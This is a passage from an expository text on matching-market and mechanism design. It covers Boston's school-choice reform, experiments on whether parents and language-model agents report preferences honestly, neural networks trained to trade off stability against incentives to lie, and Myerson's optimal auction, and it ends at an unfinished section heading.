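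The city then gave the economists its data. In 2001–02, 151 students listed the Lyndon first, for 50 seats, but only 45 listed it second. Those 45 had no chance of getting in, because a school with more first-choice applicants than seats fills up in the first round. Listing such a school second also hurts a student's chances at her third choice, which considers her only after the students who ranked it first or second. The West Zone Parents Group warned its roughly 180 members about this and told them to find a "safe" second choice.

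Families without such a group made the mistake more often. The Timilty, a middle school that took students from the whole city, had 263 seats, but 618 students listed it first and 536 listed it second.

Of the 15,135 students in the analysis, 2,910 put two of these oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists. Of those, 782 (27 per cent) got no school they had listed, compared with 5 to 9 per cent of all applicants, depending on the grade. Sixty-three of the 782 would have had a place if they had deleted their second choice.

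Sixty-three is a small number in a city of this size, but it is a lower limit, because the economists counted only an error they could identify without knowing what a family really wanted. If the 782 had dropped their first choice instead, 308 of them would have had a place, though some may have thought that choice worth the gamble. The data show that some families played the system well and others badly, but not how much the city lost as a result.

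The old rule looked successful because between 77 and 86 per cent of students got the school they had listed first. But at a public hearing in June 2005, a parent of four described having to tell other parents, "don't make your first choice your first choice". The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who do not strategise or do it badly. He also wanted the district to be able to learn from the lists which schools families actually preferred. England banned essentially the same kind of rule in 2007 because, according to *Trade-offs in School Choice* (2014), it was thought to favour sophisticated families.

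Pathak and Sönmez (2008) formalized the superintendent's argument in *Leveling the Playing Field*. In their model, sincere students always submit their true lists, and sophisticated students submit the list that is best for them given everyone else's lists. They proved that under the old rule, sincere students in effect lose their priority to sophisticated students at every school except their first choice.

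Suppose Dana and Fay are sophisticated and Eli is sincere. Under the old rule, Dana lists River first, Fay lists Park first, and Fay gets Park even though Eli has higher priority there. Under deferred acceptance, Eli would get Park and Fay would get Hill. In general, each sophisticated student does at least as well under the old rule as under deferred acceptance, provided the sophisticated students settle on the equilibrium that is best for them. Consistent with this, the leader of the West Zone Parents Group testified against the change and asked for more information for parents instead.

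The theorem does not imply that every naive family gained from the reform. Under the old rule, a sincere student can benefit when other sincere students list her first choice second. Fay benefits in this way whether or not she is sophisticated. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large random markets in which schools sort students into only a few priority classes. Among both sincere and sophisticated students, they found many who prefer the old rule and many who prefer deferred acceptance. The change to a strategyproof rule removed the reward for knowing how to play, but it did not necessarily make less informed families better off.

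### What deferred acceptance costs

In the example, deferred acceptance assigns Dana to River and Eli to Park, though each one's first choice is the other's school. If they swapped, Fay would still be at Hill. The rule does not allow the swap because Fay has higher priority at Park than Dana does. Fay gets nothing from that priority, because her application to Park displaces Dana, who displaces Eli at River, who then displaces Fay at Park.

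An allocation is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. As the example shows, deferred acceptance does not guarantee this for students. No other allocation can make every student strictly better off than the best stable matching does, though one may improve the outcome for some students while the rest stay where they are.

In *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009) measured the loss in New York, where they had helped introduce deferred acceptance for more than 90,000 students a year. Many of the city's schools sort applicants into broad groups and use a lottery within each group. Deferred acceptance treats a better lottery number as if it were a real priority. About 1,500 students (1.9 per cent of the sample) could have attended a school they preferred without harming anyone else or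 violating a real priority. About 4,300 more (5.5 per cent) could have gained if the city had also overridden real priorities. The same losses were negligible in Boston.

These counts assume that families would have submitted the same lists under a rule that made the improvements. They might not have, because Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth also proved that any strategyproof rule that sometimes gives a student a better assignment than deferred acceptance must also sometimes give a student a worse one. A short argument shows why this is true in systems where a school with a free seat must take any student who asks.

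Suppose such a rule existed and in some case gave a student a school $s$ that she prefers to her place under deferred acceptance. If she instead lists only $s$, the new rule must still give her $s$, because otherwise a student who truly wanted only $s$ could get it by submitting the longer list. With the same short list, deferred acceptance must leave her without a place, because otherwise she could have gained by submitting it.

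The new rule places every student whom deferred acceptance places, plus one whom deferred acceptance leaves unplaced, so it fills more seats. Some school must therefore have an empty seat under deferred acceptance and gain a student under the new rule. That student prefers this school to what deferred acceptance gave her, and the school had room for her, so the deferred acceptance matching would not be stable, which is a contradiction.

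Top trading cycles, which Boston also considered, is strategyproof and Pareto-efficient but does not guarantee stability. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Dana points to Park, Park to Eli, Eli to River, and River to Dana. This forms a cycle, so Dana and Eli each get the school they point to and leave. The process then repeats with the remaining students. A student cannot gain by pointing elsewhere, because the cycles that form before she leaves do not depend on her list, and any chain that would give her a school stays in place until she uses it. In other cases, some students do worse than under deferred acceptance, as the theorem implies.

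A community task force in Boston recommended top trading cycles in 2003. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues told the School Committee that the choice between top trading cycles and deferred acceptance depended on whether anyone would mind if two families traded their priorities. At first nobody seemed to mind. But the superintendent's memo suggested that some priorities, such as the one for having a sibling at a school, are specific to a child and a school and should not be traded. The city chose deferred acceptance.

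Another objection is that deferred acceptance ignores how strongly families prefer one school to another. Suppose three families all prefer Park to River and River to Hill, and a lottery alone decides who has priority. Two of them value the schools at 9, 3 and 0, and the third values them at 6, 5 and 0. Under deferred acceptance they submit identical lists, and each has a one-in-three chance of each school. The expected value is 4 for each of the first two families and about 3.7 for the third.

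Under the old rule, the third family can list River first and be sure to get it, which is worth 5. Each of the other two then has an even chance of Park, and that chance is worth 4.5. All three families expect to do better than under deferred acceptance. Abdulkadiroğlu, who had helped persuade Boston to drop the old rule, made this case for it with Che and Yasuda in 2011.

The gain depends on the third family knowing what the other two will do. When Featherstone and Niederle tested the old rule in a laboratory, many participants submitted false lists but did not find the best ones, even after repeated practice. Families outside the laboratory seem to find choosing a good false list no easier, since 2,910 students in Boston wasted their second choice.

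### Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance

In 2010 Onur Kesten proposed a way to keep most of deferred acceptance and recover what it wastes. His rule is called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, or EADA. A simplified version by Tang and Yu works as follows:

1. Run deferred acceptance.
2. Find the schools that rejected nobody, and make their assignments final.
3. Remove those schools and students, and repeat with the rest.

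In the example, Hill rejects nobody, so Fay's place there becomes final. With Fay gone, Dana applies to Park and Eli to River, and nobody displaces either of them. Kesten's original version identifies students like Fay, whose tentative place at a school causes another student's rejection before they lose it themselves. Students state in advance whether they will waive a priority when keeping it would not help them.

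If everyone is honest, EADA's result is Pareto-efficient and no student does worse than under deferred acceptance. Fay has justified envy because Dana now has a seat at Park despite having lower priority there, but Fay could not have kept that seat anyway. By the theorem above, EADA cannot be strategyproof. Its supporters reply that a family can gain by lying only when other families submit certain combinations of lists, and the family does not know those lists. Flanders has considered using EADA.

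A 2024 experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten gives that reply some support. Students played the same kind of market for 20 rounds with full information. Sixty-seven per cent of lists were honest under EADA, compared with 44 per cent under deferred acceptance, even though only EADA can reward a lie. EADA produced a Pareto-efficient result in 44 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on how students were asked for consent, compared with 6 per cent for deferred acceptance.

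### Whether people tell the truth

Strategyproofness means that a participant cannot gain by misreporting her preferences, but it does not ensure that she understands or believes this. In laboratory studies of deferred acceptance, the share of honest lists has ranged from 16 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Almost all the participants in these studies were university students, whereas in most cities parents fill in the forms.

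Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, recruited 324 parents around Colchester, England, and 216 students for comparison. Each market had 18 people competing for 18 seats at seven schools. A participant earned £55 for getting her first choice and £2 for her last. She knew her own priority at each school and how many others had that school as their first choice, and she submitted one list. A third of the parents faced deferred acceptance, a third faced EADA, and a third faced a rule that minimises the total of everyone's ranks. The housing office used this last rule in the three-tenant example.

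| Parents' results | Deferred acceptance | EADA | Smallest total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted an honest list | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Got a worse school by misreporting | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Got a better school by misreporting | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Average rank of school if all were honest | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
| Average rank of school in the experiment | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Had justified envy, by true preferences | 14% | 29% | 51% |

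Three-quarters of parents misreported their preferences under a rule where misreporting could not help them, and students did so at about the same rate. 88 per cent of the parents passed a quiz on how their rule worked, so few had misunderstood the instructions. Parents who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to submit an honest list.

The 26 per cent makes the problem look worse than it was. It includes only lists that match the true order of all seven schools exactly, so someone who swaps her two least favourite schools counts as misreporting. A common strategy was to move a school down the list because it seemed out of reach, which does no harm if the school really is out of reach. Under deferred acceptance, only 14 of 108 parents ended up with a worse school because of their own list, but those 14 lost more than two places on average.

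The same habits did more harm under the other two rules. If participants had submitted honest lists, EADA would have improved the average rank by 0.28 compared with deferred acceptance. In the experiment, the improvement was only 0.10, which could be due to chance. At least one participant in each EADA market could have gained by submitting a particular false list, but nobody found such a list.

Freer and colleagues then replaced some of the submitted lists with honest ones in a simulation. EADA reached a Pareto-efficient result in 2.6 per cent of markets at the observed level of honesty, 33 per cent when 70 per cent of lists were honest, and 72 per cent when 90 per cent were. Much of the disagreement with the 2024 experiment may therefore be due to how honest the participants were.

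People also misreport when much more is at stake. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Rees-Jones, which found that some applicants in the American doctors' match submit rankings that do not fit their preferences. Some real systems also give people a reason to misreport. New York let students list at most 12 schools, so a student who wanted to list more had to decide which to leave out. Between 72 and 80 per cent of applicants listed fewer than 12, so the limit did not affect them.

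### Making honesty obvious

Some strategyproof rules are easier to trust than others. In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard that captures part of the difference. A rule is obviously strategyproof if, whenever a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Serial dictatorship meets this standard when tenants choose in person. If a tenant takes her favourite of the remaining flats, she gets it, and any other choice gives her a flat she likes less. Deferred acceptance does not meet it, because Fay might end up at Hill if she is honest and might get River if she lists it first. To see that honesty is still best, she has to compare her honest list with the other one separately for each set of lists Dana and Eli might submit.

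The standard applies to the procedure and not only to the final allocation, as two auctions show. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at \$30 might get nothing by bidding \$30, and might win it for almost nothing by bidding \$40. Bidding her true value is still her best strategy, but not obviously so. In an ascending auction with the same outcome, the price rises and she decides at each step whether to stay in. She gains nothing by leaving and risks nothing by staying until the price reaches \$30, after which she can only lose by staying. People play closer to the best strategy in the ascending auction.

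School districts can rarely use this solution. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that deferred acceptance has no obviously strategyproof version for arbitrary priorities, although one exists if the schools' priority orders are similar enough. In a district that favours siblings and neighbours, they usually aren't, because each school ranks children differently.

Explaining the mechanism better may be the practical alternative. Zhu and colleagues tested this on four older language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, chosen because they still made enough mistakes to study. Each market had four applicants and four schools. With an ordinary description of deferred acceptance, the models put 4.2 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order. When the description added that a rejection passes the application on to the next choice, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Prompts that asked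 the models to plan through the rounds or to think about their opponents' beliefs made play worse overall.

### When language models file the lists

Families may soon have an AI agent fill out the form for them. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested how two models from 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, act on a person's behalf. In each market, five agents with fixed rankings applied for five places. The researchers told every agent everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies as easy as possible to find. They described each rule without naming it or saying that honesty was the best strategy. They ran 100 markets for every combination of model, rule, set of preferences and setting (jobs, high schools or nurseries).

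The tests of deferred acceptance and EADA reused the instructions and some of the preferences from the 2024 experiment with students. In the two sets of preferences compared directly, about 55 per cent of people had been honest under deferred acceptance and about 70 per cent under EADA. The models were honest 95 per cent of the time under deferred acceptance and 87 per cent under EADA. Unlike people, they were more truthful under deferred acceptance, which is the strategyproof rule of the two. Under serial dictatorship in a random order, honesty was 99 to 100 per cent.

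The models misreported their preferences far more under the Boston rule, where misreporting usually got them a place at least as good as truthful reporting would have. Under EADA, misreporting often left them worse off.

Top trading cycles did not fit the pattern. It is strategyproof and EADA is not, but Gemini was generally less honest under top trading cycles, with truth-telling rates mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under top trading cycles than under EADA. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood the more complicated rules or reasoned too cleverly about them. GPT-5.2 was also less honest when the places were described as jobs than when they were described as schools, although the game was identical.

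The agents sometimes named the rule and its best strategy in their written reasoning, though the instructions mentioned neither. They had probably recognised a textbook problem. If so, part of their honesty comes from sixty years of published theory about these rules and might not extend to a new rule, such as a trained network.

Agents seem to help under a strategyproof rule. An agent that submits its family's true list avoids the mistakes that kept 14 parents in Colchester from getting a better school, and a family without an agent can do just as well by being honest. The efficiency loss remains because the rule itself causes it.

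Agents would make it easy for families to game the Boston rule, much as Conitzer and Sandholm predicted in 2002. If only some families have good agents, Pathak and Sönmez's theorem describes the result, and the other families are in the position of the sincere students. If every family has a good agent, the advantage largely disappears. Ergin and Sönmez proved in 2006 that when all students are sophisticated and priorities are strict, every equilibrium of the Boston rule is a stable matching, and deferred acceptance already finds the best stable matching for students. Where lotteries decide most places, capable agents might instead find the equilibria that reward strong preferences, which people in experiments could not find, but nobody has tested this.

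EADA is the hardest of these rules to judge. Its benefits depend on honesty, and if the simulation carries over to other markets, 87 per cent honesty would be enough to recover much of the efficiency that the Colchester parents lost. But EADA relies on profitable lies being hard to find. The agents in these experiments mostly failed to find them, but GPT-5.2 ran without extended reasoning, and more capable models may succeed. A city that adopted EADA would have to keep testing it against new models, which deferred acceptance would not require.

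All of this assumes the agent has an accurate ranking of the family's preferences. In the experiments, the researchers gave each model a complete ranking, so reporting honestly only required copying it. A real agent would have to work out the ranking from conversations with parents who may not have visited every school. If it gets the ranking wrong, deferred acceptance will use the wrong ranking to assign the child.

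## Neural networks that match two sides of a market

No rule for a two-sided market can be both always stable and strategyproof for everyone, so a designer who wants more stability has to accept more incentive to lie, and vice versa. Theory provides only a few rules to choose from. Deferred acceptance is always stable, but participants can sometimes gain by lying. Random serial dictatorship, in which participants pick partners in a random order, removes any gain from lying but is often unstable. In *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to explore the compromises between these two rules.

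### From rankings to match probabilities

The network takes in everyone's rankings as numerical scores and outputs the probability that each worker matches with each firm. A possible partner's score is the number of places it stands above "no match" on the list, divided by the number of possible partners. Unacceptable partners rank below "no match" and get negative scores. A firm that accepts three workers and ranks them w2, w1, w3 scores them 1, 2/3 and 1/3. A worker whose list reads f1, f2, no match, f3 scores the firms 2/3, 1/3 and −1/3.

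With four workers and four firms, this gives 32 input numbers, which pass through four layers of 256 units. The network produces two tables of positive scores for the possible pairs. A mask sets a pair's scores to zero if either member finds the other unacceptable. The program rescales the first table so that each worker's scores, including one for no match, add up to 1, and does the same for each firm in the second table. A pair's match probability is the smaller of its two rescaled scores. A pair with 0.6 in the workers' table and 0.4 in the firms' table matches with probability 0.4.

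Taking the smaller entry ensures that nobody's match probabilities add up to more than 1. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, any table with this property describes a lottery over actual matchings, so a clearinghouse could draw a matching from it. Nobody gets two partners or a partner they listed as unacceptable, whatever parameters training produces. The design does not guarantee stability or honest reporting, which training can only encourage.

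### Measuring instability

In a lottery, a worker and a firm have a grievance if each might end up with someone they like less than each other. Ravindranath and colleagues call a lottery stable only if no pair has such a grievance, which is the strictest of the usual definitions. To measure how far a rule falls short, write $g_{wf}$ for the probability that worker $w$ matches with firm $f$, $p_{wf}$ for the worker's score for the firm, and $q_{wf}$ for the firm's score for the worker. The stability violation of a pair is

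$$\mathrm{stv}_{wf}=\Big(\sum_{w'} g_{w'f}\,\max\{q_{wf}-q_{w'f},0\}\Big)\Big(\sum_{f'} g_{wf'}\,\max\{p_{wf}-p_{wf'},0\}\Big)$$

where both sums include the possibility of no match, which has a score of 0. The first bracket is the firm's average shortfall from having someone it likes less than $w$, and the second is the worker's average shortfall from having a firm she likes less than $f$. The product is zero unless both would gain from a switch. When the two sides are equal in size, the violation for the whole market is the sum over all pairs divided by the number of workers.

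Ravindranath and colleagues use the same market of three workers and three firms that illustrated deferred acceptance in the doctors' match. Random serial dictatorship, with all six participants in the random order, gives these probabilities:

| | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 11/24 | 1/4 | 7/24 |
| w2 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| w3 | 3/8 | 0 | 5/8 |

Worker w2 and firm f2 are each other's first choice, yet they match only three times in four. The rest of the time, f2 gets w1, whom it scores 2/3 lower, so its average shortfall is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. Worker w2 has a 1/6 chance of a firm she scores 1/3 lower and a 1/12 chance of one she scores 2/3 lower, so her average shortfall is 1/6 × 1/3 + 1/12 × 2/3 = 1/9. The pair's violation is the product of the two shortfalls, 1/6 × 1/9, or about 0.019. Two other pairs together add just under 0.008, and dividing the total by three gives about 0.009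 for the market.

This number depends on the even spacing of the scores, which is a convention, since a ranking doesn't measure how much more a worker likes one firm than another. If the violation is exactly zero, the lottery is stable under any spacing.

### Measuring the gain from a lie

The missing information about strength of preference matters more for honesty. A lie may lower a worker's chance of getting her first choice but raise her chance of getting her second, and whether she gains depends on how much she values each. Ravindranath and colleagues therefore use a demanding definition, which requires honesty to be best for every set of values that fits her ranking. This is equivalent to first-order stochastic dominance, which means that honesty must give her at least as good a chance of her first choice as any lie would, at least as good a chance of one of her top two, and so on down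 the list.

Regret measures the largest breach of this condition. If $f_{(j)}$ is worker $w$'s true $j$-th choice, $\succ_w$ her true ranking, $\succ'_w$ a false one and $\succ_{-w}$ the rankings of everyone else, then

$$\mathrm{regret}_w=\max_{\succ'_w}\;\max_{k}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big[g_{wf_{(j)}}(\succ'_w,\succ_{-w})-g_{wf_{(j)}}(\succ_w,\succ_{-w})\Big]$$

where $k$ runs over the firms she finds acceptable. Suppose that only one lie is worth considering and that it changes her chances as follows:

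| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | One of her top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest list | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| False list | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Her chance of her first choice falls by 0.05, her chance of one of her top two rises by 0.10, and her chance of one of her top three stays at 1. Her regret is the largest of these changes, 0.10.

If her first choice is worth 1 to her, her second $v$ and her third 0, the lie changes her expected value by $0.15v-0.05$. She gains if $v$ is above 1/3, and as $v$ approaches 1 her gain approaches 0.10, which equals her regret. Ravindranath and colleagues proved that regret is always the most a participant could gain by lying if all her values are between 0 and 1. Any such values are a weighted sum of simpler ones, each of which gives 1 to her top $k$ choices and 0 to the rest, with weights that add up to at most 1. Her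 gain is the same weighted sum of the changes in her top-$k$ chances, so it cannot exceed the largest of those changes.

### The learned frontier

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two faults, each averaged over the sampled markets:

$$\lambda\cdot\mathrm{stv}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\mathrm{regret}$$

Only stability counts at $\lambda=1$ and only honesty at $\lambda=0$. Networks trained with different values of $\lambda$ trace a frontier between the two.

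For each sampled market, the program tries every false list for every participant, keeps the most profitable one and adjusts the network to reduce the gain from it. This is feasible because four firms and the option of no match can be ranked in only 120 ways. Trying every list also gives the exact regret for every market the program tests, whereas a search over auction bids can miss the most profitable lie.

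Ravindranath and colleagues trained each network on about 51 million simulated markets with four workers and four firms, and tested it on another 204,800. Each network took 4.6 hours to train on one graphics processor. In the basic setting, participants' rankings were random and independent, and each list had a one-in-five chance of being cut short at a random point. In three other settings, each participant had a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of adopting a ranking shared by their side of the market.

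They compared the networks with deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and random serial dictatorship, and with mixtures that choose between these rules by lottery. With $\lambda=0$, the network had almost no regret and was about as unstable as random serial dictatorship. With $\lambda$ close to 1, it behaved much like deferred acceptance. At values in between, the networks beat every mixture. When preferences had little in common, some networks gave much less reason to lie than deferred acceptance did and were almost as stable. When preferences were more alike, some were much more stable than random serial dictatorship and had only slightly more regret.

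Part of the advantage over random serial dictatorship comes from the mask. Serial dictatorship lets people pick a partner without the partner's consent, so it can give a firm a worker it would rather not hire. Top trading cycles has the same problem, and Ravindranath and colleagues added these unwanted matches to both rules' instability scores. The mask also has a drawback. Networks trained mainly for honesty produced lower welfare than random serial dictatorship, which suggests that it is hard to respect both sides' refusals and still remove every reason to lie.

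### How far the results carry

Ravindranath and colleagues simulated all the preferences because they could not find a suitable public dataset. They describe some of their networks as "provably almost as stable as DA", but their evidence is an average over a sample. Their theorems show that a rule with zero expected regret is strategyproof, except in cases that never arise, and that a rule with zero expected violation is stable with the same exception. The theorems do not show what a small average implies for a particular participant. The test covered a minute share of the possible markets, since eight participants with 120 possible rankings each can produce about $4\times10^{16}$ of them.

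The welfare figures assume that everyone reports their preferences honestly, even under rules that reward some lies. Ravindranath and colleagues expect their networks would compare better with deferred acceptance if lies were allowed for, because the networks give less reason to lie. This is plausible, but they did not simulate it.

Market size is a more serious concern. The most attractive networks improve on deferred acceptance by reducing the reward for lying, but that reward is already small in large markets where participants rank few options, such as the doctors' match. Lying can gain far more in a market where four firms nearly all rank the same four workers. The learned compromise therefore looks most useful in small markets, or in markets where everyone ranks almost everyone on the other side.

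### Exact solutions for three on each side

The networks beat mixtures of three older rules, but this doesn't show how close they came to the best possible rule. For very small markets, linear programming can find that rule. *Minimizing Instability in Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism Using A Linear Programming Approach* (Sugano, 2025) requires exact strategyproofness for both students and schools and searches for the least unstable lottery. Even with three students and three schools, the direct version of the problem has 419,904 variables. For the networks' four-by-four markets, where participants can also reject partners, it would have about $7\times10^{17}$.

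Sugano assumes that everyone prefers any partner to none and must rank every possible partner. With two students and two schools, a rule can then be both stable and strategyproof for both sides. The rule matches any student and school that are each other's first choice, and if there are none, it gives the first student her favourite. The usual impossibility proof for markets of this size relies on a participant falsely declaring a partner unacceptable, which Sugano's assumption rules out. With three on each side, stability and strategyproofness conflict again, because participants can gain by reordering their lists.

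| Three students, three schools | Average instability | Worst-case instability |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship (two versions) | 0.62–0.65 | 1.33 |
| Strategyproof rule with the lowest average | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Strategyproof rule with the lowest worst case | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The two optimised rules in the table also leave nobody without a partner. Sugano's measure of instability is the number of blocking pairs if a rule uses no lottery, but for lotteries it differs from the measure Ravindranath and colleagues used. In the market where w2 and f2 are not matched with each other a quarter of the time, random serial dictatorship scores 0.25 on Sugano's measure and 0.009 on theirs, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

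Even so, random serial dictatorship looks like a weak benchmark in the table. At this size, a rule can be just as strategy-proof with little more than a third of the instability. Networks that beat random serial dictatorship, or mixtures that include it, could still be some way from the best available compromise between strategy-proofness and stability.

Sugano also extended the idea to larger markets by hand. The extended rule runs serial dictatorship until two participants remain on each side, then matches any pair who prefer each other to the alternatives. In simulations with up to ten participants on each side, it reduced the number of blocking pairs by about 0.25 on average. This gain did not grow with the market, so the rule does not yet reproduce most of the improvement found with three participants on each side.

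### Compromises with a proven degree of strategyproofness

A designer can also relax strategyproofness and still prove a guarantee that holds for every set of reports. Mennle and Seuken did this in *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) for one-sided problems such as housing, where the flats have no preferences.

Their main example is the Probabilistic Serial rule, which treats each flat as a cake. All tenants eat at the same speed, each from her favourite remaining cake. The share of a cake that a tenant eats is her probability of getting that flat. Suppose tenant 1 ranks the flats a, b, c, tenant 2 ranks them b, a, c, and tenant 3 ranks them b, c, a.

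1. Tenant 1 starts on a, while the other two share b and finish it at time 1/2.
2. Tenant 2 joins tenant 1 at a, which they finish at time 3/4. Tenant 3 moves to c.
3. All three finish c together at time 1.

Tenant 1 gets a with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If she instead claims to like b best, she gets a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/6. If she places no value on c, she gains from the lie only if she values b more than three-quarters as much as a.

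Mennle and Seuken turned this threshold into a general measure. Values are scaled so that each participant's last choice is worth 0. A rule is $r$-partially strategyproof if reporting honestly is best for everyone who values each option at no more than $r$ times any option she ranks above it, whatever the others report. The largest such $r$ is the rule's degree of strategyproofness, and a degree of 1 means full strategyproofness. Probabilistic Serial has a degree of 3/4 with three tenants and three flats, and 1/2 with four of each. Its degree approaches 1 as the numbers of tenants and of copies of each type of flat grow.

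They also found a simple test for whether a rule has any positive degree. Suppose a tenant swaps two neighbouring entries on her list. If the swap changes her chances, it must raise her chance of the flat she moved up, and it must not affect her chances of any flat she ranked above both. Full strategyproofness also requires that the swap not affect her chances of any flat she ranked below both.

Regret limits how much anyone can gain by lying, while the degree identifies people who cannot gain at all. Tenant 1's lie raises her chance of one of her top two flats from 3/4 to 5/6, which is a regret of about 0.08. The worker in the earlier example had a similar regret, 0.10, but the same lie would help anyone who valued her second choice at more than a third of her first, so a rule that allows it has a degree of at most 1/3. A housing office could use the degree to give tenants truthful advice: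 "If you like your first choice much more than your second, and so on down your list, fill in the form honestly." A degree close enough to 1 guarantees a small regret, but the converse is false.

*Hybrid Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2013) studies rules that choose by lottery between a strategyproof rule and a more efficient one. When these are random serial dictatorship and Probabilistic Serial, respectively, a designer can set any target degree of strategyproofness below 1 and still give Probabilistic Serial some positive share of the lottery. A larger share increases efficiency but lowers the degree of strategyproofness.

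Random serial dictatorship and the Boston rule do not combine this way. Suppose six tenants are matched to six flats, and a lottery settles ties. Two tenants rank the flats a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other four rank them c, b, f, d, a, e. If one of the first two swaps c and d on her list, her chances under serial dictatorship stay exactly the same. Under the Boston rule, her chance of getting one of her true top four rises from 5/6 to 1, because she no longer spends a round applying for c, which another tenant took in the first round.

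A mixture that uses the Boston rule just 1 per cent of the time therefore rewards this lie, whatever values she puts on the flats, so its degree of strategyproofness is zero. Yet the regret from the lie is only about 0.0017, which would look excellent in a test of a neural network. That figure is also a fair measure of the stakes, since a tenant who stays honest loses very little. But an office that used this mixture could no longer truthfully tell every tenant that honesty is her best strategy. It could not even use how strongly tenants prefer one flat to another to identify a group for whom honesty is always best.

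These guarantees hold for every set of reports, but computing them can take as much work as computing exact regret. To find the degree for 16 tenants and four types of flat, a program has to check a large share of the more than $10^{22}$ possible sets of lists. The theory also deals with the tradeoff between honesty and efficiency in one-sided markets, so it does not provide a proven alternative to the networks' compromise between honesty and stability.

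### Dividing resources without money

A similar conflict arises when an organisation divides a resource such as computing time among users who do not pay for it. The proportional fairness rule, which maximises the product of the users' utilities, works well if they are honest, but they can sometimes gain by misreporting. Zeng and colleagues have trained two networks to reduce this trade-off. ExS-Net (2023) can leave part of the resource unused so that users gain less by lying, while RPF-Net (2025) adjusts the proportionally fair division with a learned correction.

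Both networks come with generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can perform on new cases than on its training sample. Unlike the bound for RegretNet, the auction network, RPF-Net's bounds extend to new cases from a different distribution. All these bounds cover only average performance.

### Larger markets

Checking every possible lie soon becomes impossible as markets grow. With ten firms and the option of no match, each worker has almost 40 million possible rankings. Ravindranath and colleagues suggest limiting the length of lists. If workers could name at most three of the ten firms, only 821 lists would be possible. Another solution is to build the network so that no search is necessary. Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) did this in *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples*, using a serial dictatorship whose order the network learns.

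*MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, 2026) uses a different construction for markets of 100 to 2,000 students and ten schools. For each student, its network takes in the other students' preferences, the schools' priorities and the number of places, and outputs the probability that each school is open to her. She then gets the first school on her list that is open. Her list doesn't affect these probabilities, and the order of two neighbouring schools on it matters only if both are open and every school above them is closed. In that case she gets whichever she listed first, so listing schools in her true order of preference is always her best strategy.

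In Sun and Yokoo's simulations, the schools had places for 60 per cent of the students and could together exceed their targets by up to 5 per cent of the number of students. When schools share an allowance like this, a stable matching may not exist. The network produced less justified envy than random serial dictatorship and left fewer usable places empty than deferred acceptance. It also spread unfairness more evenly across students, but average welfare was slightly lower than under either rule. Training for 1,000 students took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

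Sun and Yokoo's network guarantees that students cannot gain by lying, but not that schools stay within capacity. The network Ravindranath and colleagues built does the reverse. Sun and Yokoo's training penalizes the network when the expected number of students at a school exceeds its limit, but in a few simulated markets the expected overflow was still slightly more than allowed. A district choosing between the two networks would have to decide whether overfull classrooms or small rewards for lying would be easier to justify. Sun and Yokoo's guarantee against gains from lying also covers only students. Their approach works at this scale partly because schools rank applicants by fixed priorities and have nothing to misreport, unlike hospitals in the doctors' match.

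## Neural auctions and the measurement of incentives to lie

A program can test a small matching network against every possible false ranking, but it can't test an auction network against every false bid, because a bid can take any value. Researchers still applied machine learning to auctions before matching, because theorists had made slow progress since solving the single-item case in 1981, and because revenue is a single number that training can maximize.

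### Myerson's auction for one item

Suppose a seller has one painting and two bidders. She knows that Iris's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and Jon's anything from 0 to 2. Myerson's auction converts each bid $v$ into a virtual value,

$$\phi(v)=v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

where $F(v)$ is the probability that the bidder's value is below $v$ and $f(v)$ is the density at $v$. For a value spread evenly between 0 and $\bar v$, this comes to $2v-\bar v$. The bidder with the highest virtual value wins, unless it is negative, and pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

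If Iris bids 0.8 and Jon bids 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4. Iris wins and pays 0.7, although Jon values the painting more. A second-price auction would have sold it to Jon for 0.8, so the seller earns 0.1 less here. The seller earns more if Jon bids 1.5, because he then wins and pays 1.3, whereas a second-price auction would still charge him 0.8.

The auction is strategyproof because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. When both bidders' values range from 0 to 1, it reduces to a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5 and earns 0.417 on average.

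Myerson's solution assumes that bidders' values are independent. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses neural networks for single-item auctions with correlated values.

### Why two items are harder

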